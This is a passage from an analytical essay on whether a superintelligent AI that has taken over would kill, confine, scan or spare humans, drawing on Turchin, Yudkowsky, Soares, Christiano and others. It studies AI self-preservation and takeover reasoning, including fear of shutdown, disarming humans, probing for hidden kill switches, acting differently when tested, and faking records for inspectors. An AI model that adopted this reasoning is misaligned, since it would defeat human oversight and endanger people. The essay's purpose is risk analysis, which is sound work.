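| probably useless, harmless | 10<sup>−10</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 0 | Kill them |
| possibly useful, dangerous | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | Kill them |
| possibly useful, confined | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>−11</sup> | Keep them |

In the third case, humans have only a one-in-a-million chance of doing any damage, but that damage would halve what the AI could achieve. In the fourth, the AI doubles the resources it devotes to humans so that it can guard them, which cuts the chance of damage to one in ten billion. A prudent AI might therefore keep humans alive and take away any power they had to threaten it.

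Turchin thinks the danger humans pose to an AI would rarely justify killing everyone. He is most worried about what he calls a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet a superintelligence. Such an AI has good reason to fear being switched off, but it depends on people to run the power stations and make its chips, and an attempt at mass killing would provoke the resistance it fears. By the time it could manage without people, it might be a cloud of tiny robots in the ocean that even nuclear weapons could not reach. Turchin suspects there is hardly any period in which an AI would be independent of humans but still vulnerable to them.

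This is a good reason for an AI not to attack too early, but it leaves out the lasting danger that people who have built one superintelligence might build another. Being able to withstand bombs would not protect the AI from an equal. The AI could forbid people to try, but it would then have to watch billions of resourceful people forever. Whether it did that or killed them would depend on which took fewer resources.

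### How long the protection would last

Option value depends on having more to learn, so it shrinks as the AI learns. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that in a simple choice between developing and not developing, option value cannot exceed the value of future information. An AI that had learned everything relevant about humans would therefore gain no option value from keeping them.

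In the first case in the table, the AI keeps humans because there is one chance in ten thousand that they will prove useful. Suppose it then studies the question until it is certain. The probability is 9,999 in 10,000 that it will find humans useless, in which case *p* falls to zero and it no longer has this reason to keep them. Prudence would protect humans completely during the investigation, but would have only a one in ten thousand chance of protecting them afterwards.

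Turchin answers that the AI should keep investigating and postpone irreversible acts until it has finished improving itself and has a complete model of the universe, which might take billions of years. But the AI has no reason to wait for complete knowledge. It would stop waiting once the remaining chance of a useful discovery about humans was worth less than the resources needed to keep them, and it could reach that point long before it had explored the galaxy.

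Option value also does not protect all humans equally. A critic of letters like Turchin's argues in a counter-letter, also addressed to a future AI, that people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them. Similarly, a few thousand humans would be enough to preserve the species, and the AI could keep them in a space habitat where it controlled the air supply. Keeping eight thousand of today's roughly eight billion people would mean that 999,999 in every million died. In a survey only about human extinction, this outcome would count as survival.

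The AI might not need living humans. Turchin himself asks it to kill people, if it must, "in a reversible way", by freezing their brains or scanning them and storing the data. He estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could hold the information. If scans kept 99.9% of what might make humans useful, living humans would add only a thousandth of *pV*. In the first case in the table, that is 10<sup>−10</sup>, a tenth of what the AI would give up by keeping them alive, so it would scan everyone and then kill them.

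The argument that discourages extinction therefore also encourages one form of conversion, unwanted digital copying. The OECD chapter notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. A new forest can grow where an old one stood, and technology might one day bring back extinct species. The more capable an AI is, the more losses it can reverse, so a superintelligence would have less reason than anyone else to treat killing humans as final. A young AI might find that scanning billions of brains takes too many resources and keep people until it takes fewer. The 2023 letter that provoked the counter-letter asks an AI that is determined to kill people to at least make sure first that it can bring them back.

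### What the letters add

Turchin's letter contains about 40 arguments, and he guessed that publishing it improved humanity's chances of survival by roughly 1%. Others have written similar letters, such as *Epistle to the Successor* (2025), a revision of the 2023 letter. A reader of Turchin's letter objected that an AI would discount any argument from someone so anxious not to die. Turchin replied that his motives matter less for offers and promises, which give the AI information it could not work out alone. A superintelligence could think of all the other arguments without help, so whether they would protect people depends much more on how good they are than on whether anyone posts them.

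One argument is that powerful AIs might want to trade with each other, and an AI that had killed its makers and taken their property would look like an untrustworthy partner. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares note in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that humans could not punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. But this argument relies on punishment by other AIs, which might be as powerful as the one that broke its word.

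A harder problem is that sparing humans would take too few resources to be strong evidence that an AI is honest. If it takes a billionth of an AI's resources, a treacherous AI can do it as easily as an honest one. Greater generosity would be more convincing, but it would also raise *c*. An AI might still spare humans because refusing would make it stand out, but only if the other AIs cared how it treated its makers. They might care only about how it treated AIs like themselves. They might also have better evidence, such as from inspecting its program directly. An AI might refuse such an inspection, since showing a stranger how its mind works would also show the stranger how to attack it. Its past conduct would then matter more.

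Another argument is that attacking humans might trigger a trap. The AI's makers may have hidden code that shuts it down if it turns on them, and they may only be pretending to be helpless. Turchin adds that searching for such a device might itself set it off, so an AI could never safely confirm that there wasn't one. This might well deter a young AI. A superintelligence that had completely rebuilt itself, or had designed a successor on its own hardware, would have much less to fear. And if a human had to trigger the trap, the AI would have another reason to disarm people first.

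An AI might also be wrong about what it wants. Training could have given it a goal that it does not fully understand, or it might have hidden part of the goal from itself so that nobody could use that knowledge to blackmail it. Turchin suggests that an AI should keep its makers alive because they know what its goal was supposed to be. This reason applies only to an AI that wants to do what its makers intended, which a paperclip maximizer does not. An AI unsure of its goal would still have a reason to delay killing humans, but that reason is again option value, which would shrink as the AI came to understand its goal.

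### Whether the AI could be in a simulation

Bostrom argued in 2003 that advanced civilisations might simulate their own past so many times that most people who seem to live before such technology exists are simulated. Turchin applies this to AI. The arrival of the first superintelligence would be one of the most interesting events in history, so later civilisations would have reason to simulate it often. An AI about to kill everyone therefore could not be sure that the people were real, or that nobody was watching what it did.

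Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007 that humans use this doubt by making a public promise. If they ever built a friendly superintelligence, it would simulate the hostile AIs that might have arisen instead and switch off any that destroyed its simulated humans. A real hostile AI could not tell whether it was one of these simulations. The plan works only if the AI believes that humans somewhere will build a friendly superintelligence and keep the promise.

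Turchin estimates that, from the AI's point of view, there is a 50% chance that it is in a simulation, a 10% chance that such a simulation is testing its behaviour, and a 10% chance that such a test is mainly about how it treats its makers. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% chance that it is in such a test. An AI that failed would lose everything, so it should be willing to use up to 0.5% of its resources to pass. Turchin asks it to use a millionth, 5,000 times less.

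The forum post *Alignment by default* makes a similar comparison using an estimate by Yudkowsky. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with a shell to capture all its light. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce the energy captured by a fraction of 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The post argues that the AI would surely assign a higher probability than that to being tested.

A critic in the discussion replied that an AI knows nothing about what its simulators want. They might want the best design for a shell around the Sun or the most efficient way to use every atom on Earth, or they might be planning to get rid of humans themselves. If the AI would lose everything by failing either a test that rewards sparing humans (probability *s*) or one that rewards killing them (probability *r*), it should spare them only if *s* − *r* is greater than *c*. With *s* at 0.5% and *r* at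 0.4%, the difference is still about two million times Yudkowsky's figure for *c*. If *r* is 0.6% instead, the difference is negative and the AI should kill everyone.

So the argument depends much more on which kind of test is more likely than on the size of the numbers. A reasonable answer in the post is that people who simulate humans building an AI probably want to know whether it is safe, and few would set out to reward it for killing its makers. In most other tests, killing people would only be a side effect, and avoiding it would lower the AI's score by less than a billionth. This favours sparing humans, unless only the very best performer wins. But this reasoning assumes that the simulators resemble the AI's makers. If most civilisations lose control of their AIs, then most simulators may be AIs that killed their own makers, and a hostile AI could take its own existence as some evidence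 that this happens.

Donald Hobson raised a different objection to an early version of Turchin's letter. An AI that cares only about real paperclips should act as though its world is real, however much it doubts this, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin replied that developers may test an AI in a simulation and release it only if it behaves well, so its conduct there could affect how many real paperclips it makes. This is a good reply as long as the AI thinks it has yet to be released. *Alignment by default* suggests that the AI would remain suspicious even after finding evidence that its world was real, because a test it could detect would be useless. That explains why testers would want an AI to reason this way, but it gives the AI no reason to do so, except that the testers might later inspect its reasoning.

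All these arguments resemble Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that God exists makes it prudent to believe, because so much is at stake. Turchin accepts the comparison and suggests that the AI should give about a 1% probability to the existence of God, and some probability to the universe needing human consciousness to exist. Such possibilities are easy to invent, and for each one that favours humans somebody can invent another that doesn't. For example, humans might be one battle away from defeating the AI, or a slower start in space might expose it to a nearby exploding star. Turchin admits that his letter would have no effect on an AI whose designers had taught it to ignore this style of reasoning.

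Many of the dangers of sparing humans exist only while the AI is weak. Once it controlled the whole Solar System, humans could hardly defeat it and sparing them would barely slow it down, but it might still wonder whether it was in a simulation. Caution might therefore protect humans better when the AI is more powerful.

### Whether aliens would care

The letters give aliens much the same role as simulators. An AI that expands into space might meet another civilisation, which could judge it by what it did to its makers. Robin Hanson and colleagues have proposed a "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations spread quickly through space and we don't see them because the light from their expansion has not reached us yet. If the model is right, an AI from Earth might meet one within hundreds of millions of years. Aliens might also offer the AI something in exchange for humans. *Notes on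 fatalities from AI takeover* lists this among the reasons an AI with little concern for people might keep them alive.

The aliens would need a way to check how the AI had treated humans. An AI could keep a few contented people for display, or fake records of a flourishing population, and either might take far fewer resources than letting everyone live well. If the aliens expect this, they will ignore the evidence, and the AI will gain nothing by producing it or by keeping the humans. An AI that had treated people well would want to invite inspectors and keep records that were difficult to forge. But inspectors might not arrive for a hundred million years, and an AI with stored genomes could breed some humans shortly before they came. The 2023 letter suggests that aliens might detect this because they had picked up old radio signals from Earth or were already watching it. That is possible,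 but each added condition weakens the argument.

The visitors might also be AIs that had killed their own makers, and such AIs would have no obvious reason to punish another AI for doing the same. Turchin's hope that observers would value mercy depends on at least some of them being biological, or being AIs that still serve biological makers.

### Three ways of making decisions

A policy that some writers call "preserve progenitors" combines these considerations. An AI that follows it keeps its makers alive so that other powerful agents, including any it never meets, will treat it as restrained and trustworthy. How much this policy appeals to an AI depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to judge its options.

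Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that will cause the best results. An AI that follows it will spare humans if doing so is likely enough to prevent an attack by aliens, gain a trading partner or pass a test. The AI ignores its resemblance to other AIs that it cannot influence. It will stop having a reason to keep humans once doing so has no useful effects.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If this AI spares its makers, that is evidence that other AIs that think like it are restrained too, which is good news if it will have to live alongside them. But killing its makers might be evidence that it is ruthless and efficient, and perhaps agents like that are the ones that survive. The theory could support either act, depending on which trait the AI associates with success.

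Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every agent that uses the same decision procedure. Suppose an AI plays a single game against an exact copy of itself, in which each can share or steal. An AI following functional decision theory shares, because the copy will do whatever it does, whereas one following causal decision theory steals, because its choice has no effect on the copy. An AI that might one day meet something stronger than itself could apply functional decision theory to its treatment of humans. It would want strong agents to spare weak ones, so it would spare humans.

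A selfish AI's best reason to adopt a policy of sparing weaker agents is that the policy would protect it from stronger AIs. But a narrower rule, sparing only weaker agents that follow the rule themselves, would protect it just as well. Humans might not qualify, because they cannot show that they would follow the rule if they were the stronger ones. Functional decision theory does not require an agent to choose the most generous rule available.

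Turchin tries to include humans by comparing the AI with a hitchhiker stranded in a desert, an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver will take the hitchhiker to town only if he expects her to pay when they arrive. Paying won't benefit her once she is safe, so she gets the lift only if the driver believes she is the sort of person who would pay anyway. Turchin says an AI owes its existence to humans in the same way and should be kind to them in return.

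The comparison depends on the driver being able to tell whether the hitchhiker will pay. AI developers cannot yet reliably tell whether a system would be kind to them, and they may build it either way. If they would have built it anyway, the AI does not owe its existence to its kindness, and functional decision theory gives it no reason to be kind. Turchin concedes that somebody will probably build advanced AI whatever he does, though he notes that it would be a different AI with different goals.

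Others might bargain on behalf of humans on Earth. Suppose that in a distant part of the universe, people or aliens have kept control of their AI. If they predict that our AI will spare humans, they might use a little of their wealth as it would like, say by making paperclips, and our AI might spare humans because it predicts this offer. Philosophers call such an exchange acausal trade, because neither side ever affects the other. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* lists it, along with payment by aliens, as a possible reason for an AI to keep humans alive. The payment would need to be only slightly larger than *c*, so even a modest number of sympathetic civilisations might be able to provide it. But both sides would have to predict each other correctly without any contact, and nobody knows whether such civilisations exist or what they would want in return.

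### What kind of life the AI would provide

Distant buyers who cared about human happiness would presumably pay for happy humans, while others might want only a surviving sample of the species. An AI that keeps people for its own purposes has no reason to give them more than those purposes require. If it keeps them only in case they prove useful later, it may be enough that they stay alive, fertile and unable to cause trouble.

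Turchin saw this problem and described a "minimal benevolence" that he would accept. Nobody would die or suffer unbearably, people would be free to do what they liked within those limits, the AI would not rewrite minds against their will, and most people alive today would agree that the result was not hell. He also argued that a paperclip maximizer would have little reason to torture people, since this would ruin their value for trade. That is plausible because torture would serve no purpose here, but it is less reassuring about boredom, confinement or lifelong sedation, which might let the AI keep people alive with fewer resources. Some readers worried that the letters could replace a risk of extinction with a risk of endless suffering.

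If observers did check on human welfare, an AI might find it easier to alter people than to improve their lives. One critic of the "preserve progenitors" policy imagined humans whose nerves had been altered to make them smile for the cameras. They would still be alive and might look well to an alien inspector.

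## Whether an AI would value human experience or learn from humans

Option value gives an AI a reason to keep humans in case they turn out to have something it wants. Some writers think they already know what that is. Elon Musk says people are interesting, and the biophysicist Gregory Stock says they are useful. *Epistle to the Successor* adds that conscious human life may have a worth that no machine can supply. Each argument works only for an AI with suitable goals, and each also needs a reason why such an AI would want free, living people when a few captives or a good set of records might be enough.

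### Whether a curious AI would find people interesting

Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and said that July that its purpose was "just trying to understand the universe" (Fortune, 2023). SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Quartz. The business is now called SpaceXAI, and its website, under the heading *Understand the Universe*, describes its mission as building AI tools that help researchers solve hard problems. SpaceX's own mission, quoted from its stock-market filing in Fortune (2026), includes understanding the universe and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars", but neither mission statement mentions keeping humans alive.

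In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Elon Musk* (2026), Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would be curious about everything in it, including what becomes of humanity. He said Earth is much more interesting than Mars, which is "kind of boring" because it is mostly rocks. In his view, killing everyone would gain the AI a tiny number of extra robots, all much like the ones it already had, and lose it "the information associated with humanity".

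Musk presents this as a matter of probability and does not expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent. He wants them to be "along for the ride". If he is right, people would survive but be disempowered, though perhaps very comfortable.

Patel objected that humans may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk's answer is better than it first sounds, because humans only have to be more interesting than whatever the AI could make from the same small amount of matter. An AI that already had a billion identical robots would learn little from one more. But Patel pointed out that the AI could build a million different kinds of robot, so Musk has to show that humans would add more variety than the next new kind would.

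The argument also works only if the AI wants knowledge for its own sake. The forum post *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* contrasts people who value truth because it helps them make useful predictions with a child who just loves dinosaurs. A paperclip maximizer would study humans only to learn how they affect the supply of paperclips, and then stop. To keep studying them, it would have to be interested in humans the way the child is interested in dinosaurs.

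Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be fascinated by humans. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on their book's website, they note that chess programs win without the dedication and will to win that human players need. Similarly, curiosity is only one way of getting a mind to learn, and an AI could form and test hypotheses without it. They add that even if an AI did care about what is interesting, it could almost certainly find more interesting uses for our matter and energy.

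The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), considers how people would fare if someone built a maximally curious AI. Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he observes, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. The AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness and make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might also get bored with happy humans. Researchers have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, then returned to other experiments once they knew. After watching humans flourish for a thousand years, an AI might wonder about intelligent lizard-people instead.

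Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the AI Musk has in mind, because developers can reward only behaviour that looks curious. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would pass their tests by exploring jungles and icy moons. Once it was powerful enough, it might empty the solar system to be sure of knowing every fact about it.

Musk prefers curiosity to explicit moral rules partly because somebody would have to decide whose morality to program, and partly because he fears that an AI taught one rule might flip to its opposite. Alexander sees little evidence of such flips. He argues that if they did happen, a curious AI could flip too and come to prefer moon dust to cities.

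In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to an early failure. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident is good evidence that an instruction to be truthful can have unintended effects, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would ultimately want.

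### Whether an AI would need people as data

Musk worries about losing information, but an AI could record a great deal about humans before it killed them. In his forum post *AI Needs Us?*, Tom Dekan tries to show that no record or simulation would be good enough. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to be about as long as the list of results. If a human life is more like the coin tosses, nothing much shorter than the life itself would capture it completely.

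Dekan adds an argument from chaos theory. Predicting where a billiard ball will go after nine collisions requires accounting for the gravitational pull of a person standing next to the table, and predicting it after 56 collisions requires accounting for every particle in the universe. Human society is presumably harder to predict than billiards, so an AI that wanted to know as much as possible about humans would have to keep them alive and observe them.

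Dekan states openly that his AI must want as much knowledge as possible. He expects this because he thinks a superintelligence would have achieved most of its instrumental goals and would have little left to do except learn. But a paperclip maximizer that had all the power and technology it needed would use them to make paperclips.

An AI that loved knowledge might still have no reason to keep humans. One reader replied that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so Dekan's AI should turn people into computers to do that. Dekan answered that the AI would prefer more complex subjects. Pi is simple by Kolmogorov's measure, because a short program can generate all of its digits. But as Alexander had pointed out, random noise is more complex than people by the same measure, and an AI can make noise anywhere.

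The argument from chaos may even favour simulation. If tiny disturbances can change the course of human history, then the Earth's history is one of an enormous number of possible histories. Weather forecasters deal with chaos by running many simulations from slightly different starting points. An AI that wanted to know how humans tend to behave could likewise learn more from a thousand approximate histories than from one exact history, and would need the real humans only if it cared what these particular people did next.

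*Epistle to the Successor* offers a reason other than curiosity for an AI to study humans. Humans are a real example of an advanced species produced by evolution, and the letter suggests that data about them could help an AI deal with other biological civilisations. Since aliens could interfere with almost any plan, such data might matter to an AI with almost any final goal. The AI would still have to decide how many humans to study, and how.

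### Three ways to study human behaviour

Suppose an AI wants to understand human behaviour and has no other use for people. It could leave all eight billion free, keep eight million under its management, or scan everyone and run simulations. The figures below are invented and use the same units for what the AI learns and the resources it gives up.

| Plan | Value of what it learns | Resources used | Net value | What happens to people alive today |
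|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave eight billion free | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | They carry on with their lives |
| Manage eight million | 980 | 5 | 975 | 999 in every 1,000 die, and the rest are captives |
| Scan everyone and simulate | 850 | 1 | 849 | Everyone dies, and the AI runs copies nobody agreed to |

The AI chooses the managed population. It would leave everyone free only if what it learned from the other 7.992 billion people were worth more than 95 units, but in the table it is worth 20.

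The reason for giving them so little weight is statistical. Suppose that the AI wants to estimate what share of humans would make a certain choice, and the true share is about half. With a random sample of *n* people, the typical error is

0.5 / √*n*

This is about 0.018 percentage points for eight million people, and about 0.0006 percentage points for eight billion, treated as a sample of all the people there might be. Very few questions about human behaviour would need the extra precision.

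Averages leave out exceptional people and events. Dekan stresses that rare events can transform a complex system, and *Epistle to the Successor* mentions the few people among billions who produce ideas unlike anyone else's. If one person in a billion is like that, about eight should be alive now. A population of eight million would need 125 generations to produce one, or 3,750 years at 30 years per generation, which is longer than a human researcher could wait but not too long for an AI.

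The best case for leaving everyone free is that captivity changes how people behave. An AI could learn little about world wars or global stock markets from eight million managed people. However, it might be able to hide the management. A reader of Dekan's post imagined thousands of planets like the set of *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that he lives inside a television programme. Real people would live ordinary lives there under a partly fake sky, believing they were free, and the AI could vary the conditions between planets.

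The managed population might not last either. If studying it made the simulations worth 980 units, their net value would rise to 979 and the AI would switch to them. Dekan doubts that an AI could ever calibrate simulations of humanity successfully. The reader who imagined the fake skies replied that even a working simulation would have to be checked against the original. Checking is valuable while the AI seriously doubts the simulation's accuracy, but becomes less valuable as those doubts diminish. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious AI would scan all humans, vaporise the living ones because they were inconvenient, and run simulations until it lost interest in those too.

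People who ask whether an AI would keep humans around usually mean whether it would leave them free to live their lives. If an AI kept humans under its management, the species would survive, but almost everyone would die and the rest would lose their freedom. Simulating humans would convert them into something else, even if the copies were conscious and happy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that keeps records of humanity and sells them to distant aliens, who run digital humans in something like a zoo. They call this the most plausible story they know in which humanity lives on after such an AI, and they do not consider it a happy one.

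### Whether people would be useful helpers

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his book *Generation AI and the Transformation of Human Being*, Stock (2026) argues that an AI would have little reason to get rid of people who already work for it. They build its data centres and power stations, make its chips and mine its rare earths, and they believe this was their own idea. An AI would also not need to compete with them for living space, because it does best in a cold vacuum and people need a warm, wet planet.

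This argument assumes very little about the AI's values. More computing power and energy would help with almost any final goal, so even a paperclip maximizer would want good servants. But the argument also assumes that people remain the most efficient way to get these resources. They now have a large advantage because they already exist, while most of the robots needed to replace them throughout the economy have yet to be built.

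Stock's account of how an AI could exterminate humanity shows how that advantage might disappear. The AI waits for a century while people mass-produce robots and train them to do everything humans do. Then it switches itself off. Without power, transport or water, 95% of people die within months, and the AI later restarts and hunts down the survivors. Stock does not expect this, and supposes the AI would first have to grow tired of us. But an indifferent AI wouldn't need to tire of us. By the end of that century it would have robots for every job, and it could compare the resources they used with those used by people.

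*Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, puts the objection in general terms: "Happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem." In chess, a human and an AI together play better than a human alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use an AI for diagnosis often do worse than the same AI alone. Some people reply that a superintelligence would benefit from a diversity of perspectives. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it could design artificial minds that differed from each other far more than humans do and used less energy.

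The examples from chess and medicine concern narrow tasks, so they don't show that humans would be useless at everything. But the conclusion about freedom and happiness doesn't depend on them. Even if an AI needed human labour, it would have a reason to provide good lives only if contented people worked better than frightened or sedated ones.

The scientist James Lovelock proposed a different kind of usefulness in his 2019 book *Novacene*. He thought that intelligent machines would need a cool planet, as living things do, and would therefore preserve the life that helps keep the Earth cool. Stock's picture of AI in space is almost the opposite, and if he is right, the machines could leave. Lovelock's argument also supports preserving forests and plankton much more than it supports preserving people, whose industry has been warming the planet.

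IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) reports that, in an interview on 1 December 2026, Musk questioned whether a digital superintelligence would be resilient and said that humans could serve as a safeguard if it proved vulnerable. This reason for keeping humans requires only that the AI want to keep running or to be restarted after a disaster.

Unlike most arguments from usefulness, this one favours a large and fairly independent population. Making advanced chips takes many specialised firms, and eight thousand people in a space habitat could not rebuild that industry after, say, a solar storm destroyed the AI's hardware. But people who could restart the AI could also decide not to, or build a rival while it was down. An AI that could put shielded copies of itself in several distant places would probably trust those copies more than it trusted people.

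### Whether conscious experience would matter to an AI

Humans might also have value apart from what anyone can learn or get from them. Kanad Chakrabarti's *Epistle to the Successor* describes humans as the only known beings that generate meaning as well as process information, except perhaps for the AI itself and its immediate predecessors. It suggests that human thinking may complement the AI's own, and that an AI could show off the Earth to aliens as an "exquisite ornament".

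Some of these are claims about usefulness, and the reply about designing more varied minds applies to them too. The letter's argument about consciousness goes further. On some theories of value, a being's preferences count for much less if it isn't conscious. Scientists disagree about whether a computer could be conscious, however intelligent it was. So an AI might have to accept that its own goals hardly matter and that human ones do.

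An AI could accept that human experience is valuable and still make paperclips, because knowing that something is valuable does not mean caring about it. The value of human experience would give the AI a reason to keep humans only if it wanted conscious experience to exist. Curiosity would not be enough, because if no data can capture some part of human experience, the AI could not learn it by watching people, which only yields more data. A merely curious AI would therefore have no reason to prefer conscious people to unconscious imitations that behaved the same way.

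In his post, Dekan borrows a related argument from Iain M. Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*. Simulated people detailed enough to give accurate predictions might be conscious, in which case switching off the simulation would be mass killing. This would restrain an AI that cared about conscious beings, but such an AI would already have a reason not to kill real humans. Alexander doesn't know whether simulated humans would be conscious, and expects a merely curious AI wouldn't care.

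An AI that wanted conscious experience might not want it to be human. If computers can be conscious, the AI could create minds that use less energy than people and have richer experiences. Musk told Patel that consciousness is the important thing, that most intelligence in the future will be artificial, and that passing intelligence on is good if it "ideally" includes humans. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be satisfied as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. That may be unfair to Musk, who also called himself "very pro-human", but an AI could achieve much of the goal he described without any people.

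If only living brains can be conscious, the AI could not produce experience on chips, but it could still grow brains in tanks or breed a species that was easier to satisfy. Humans would be irreplaceable only if the AI valued specifically human experience, with human memories, friendships and jokes. Very few possible goals are that specific. An AI that had learned mostly from human writing might be more likely to have such a goal, but the writing might satisfy it as well as living humans would.

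*Epistle to the Successor* also argues that humans, if they survive, will probably go on to create conscious superintelligences, so an AI that would welcome such minds should keep humans around at least until then. But a superintelligence might be able to create them sooner by itself. Once they existed, this argument would give the AI no further reason to keep humans. Chakrabarti seems to accept this, asking the AI only for a deferral, "perhaps for hundreds of human years".

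## What sparing humanity would cost, and whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that wanted nothing from humans might still leave them alone if it gained nothing by killing them. In the earlier rule for a selfish AI, *c* was the share of its possible achievements that it would lose by keeping humans. Writers who disagree sharply about AI risk mostly agree that *c* would be tiny for a superintelligence that had already won, but not on whether it would care about humans enough to accept that loss.

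### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, says an indifferent AI would notice that living things contain energy. He recalls, from a figure he had not checked for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its space probes sooner. Launching sooner would matter because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach.

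A common reply is that the Sun and the asteroids have far more resources. Soares answers that the AI would not have to choose, and would burn the biosphere too as long as this yielded more energy than harvesting it took. The AI could also kill everyone just by using the Sun, since the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with a light-collecting shell.

The AI would also risk people building a rival. Soares thinks taking humans apart would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

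The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who replied at length under Soares's post, thinks climate damage is a more plausible cause of death. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the Earth's climate long before it finished a shell around the Sun. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also expects industrial growth to be the main danger from an indifferent AI, and mentions boiling oceans in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*.

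All three accept that a powerful AI with no reason to keep humans alive would probably kill them. But Soares says repeatedly in the discussion that his post assumes the AI is indifferent to humans and does not try to prove it.

### The sunlight that reaches the Earth

The Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of its own radius, *r*, while the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is the distance to the Earth, *d*. The Earth's share is therefore

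π*r*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = (*r* / 2*d*)<sup>2</sup>

With *r* at 6.4 million metres and *d* at 150 billion metres, this gives the fraction mentioned earlier, about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or less than half a billionth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, and gets $77.18 as his equivalent of the Earth's sunlight. Arnault would hardly notice losing that amount, but he does not give it to everyone who would like it.

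Yudkowsky's analogy works against the argument he was answering, that the Solar System is big enough to keep humans safe. An AI that leaves a hole in its shell has slightly less energy for its other goals, and it gains nothing from the hole unless it cares about something on Earth. Yudkowsky points out that if Arnault spent $77 on a biscuit, it would be almost entirely because he wanted the biscuit, not because he could afford it.

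The analogy gives no evidence about whether an AI would want to spare humans. Yudkowsky observes that even if Arnault threw away his money $77 at a time, he would run out before paying for three billion things, and there are far more possible things than that. This is a good reason to think a randomly generous AI would not choose humans. However, humans would not be a random cause to an AI that people had built and trained on human writing.

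Yudkowsky also argues that an AI that cared about people would not need a large Solar System to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more sunlight, because crops capture only a small part of the light that falls on them, but the Earth alone would still receive more than enough.

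Some people hope for an easygoing AI that takes a few gigawatts of power and stops. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would consider it a failure and build another. A lazy AI might also build a hard-working one to serve it, since that could take the least effort.

### How little an AI would gain by killing everyone

Christiano mainly complained that Soares's post didn't estimate how much the AI would gain. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, and he called the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. Soares's own figure of ten days of the sunlight that reaches the Earth supports this, because the whole Sun emits that much energy in about 0.4 milliseconds.

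The larger loss would come from delay, because an AI would have to build its first factories more carefully to keep the Earth habitable. Christiano guessed that this would slow it by something like a month, and Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be shorter than that and very likely less than a year. Even during explosive growth, a month's delay would matter little to a patient AI, because growth eventually runs into limits and such an AI cares about how much it ends up with. If the galaxies it could reach moved out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, or 120 billion months, a delay of one month would lose it less than a hundred-billionth of the total.

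| What the AI would give up | Estimated size | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output | Yudkowsky |
| Whatever it would gain by killing humans | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−12</sup> of its resources | Christiano, under Soares's post |
| Preserving the Earth, including the delay | Probably under 10<sup>−9</sup> of long-run resources | Greenblatt |
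| Keeping people only as digital copies | Perhaps 10<sup>−12</sup> of long-run resources, or less | Greenblatt |

These figures are shares of different things. Yudkowsky's is a share of one star's energy. If the AI went on to control a billion similar stars, the Earth's sunlight would be less than a billionth of a billionth of the AI's energy. None of the figures is a measurement, and Christiano's and Greenblatt's depend on guesses about how fast an AI's industry would grow.

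Guarding humans would also take few resources. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that each person could have several superintelligent police officers, which could double as helpers and would need little energy compared with the person's body. Killing everyone might still be easier, as Soares said, but the difference would be minute for an AI that had already taken over.

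Christiano concluded that with so little to gain, the AI's decision would depend on whether it had any preference at all about humans, for or against. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. People spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they mostly don't care about, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI whose concern for humans was as weak as any of these would still care enough to spare them.

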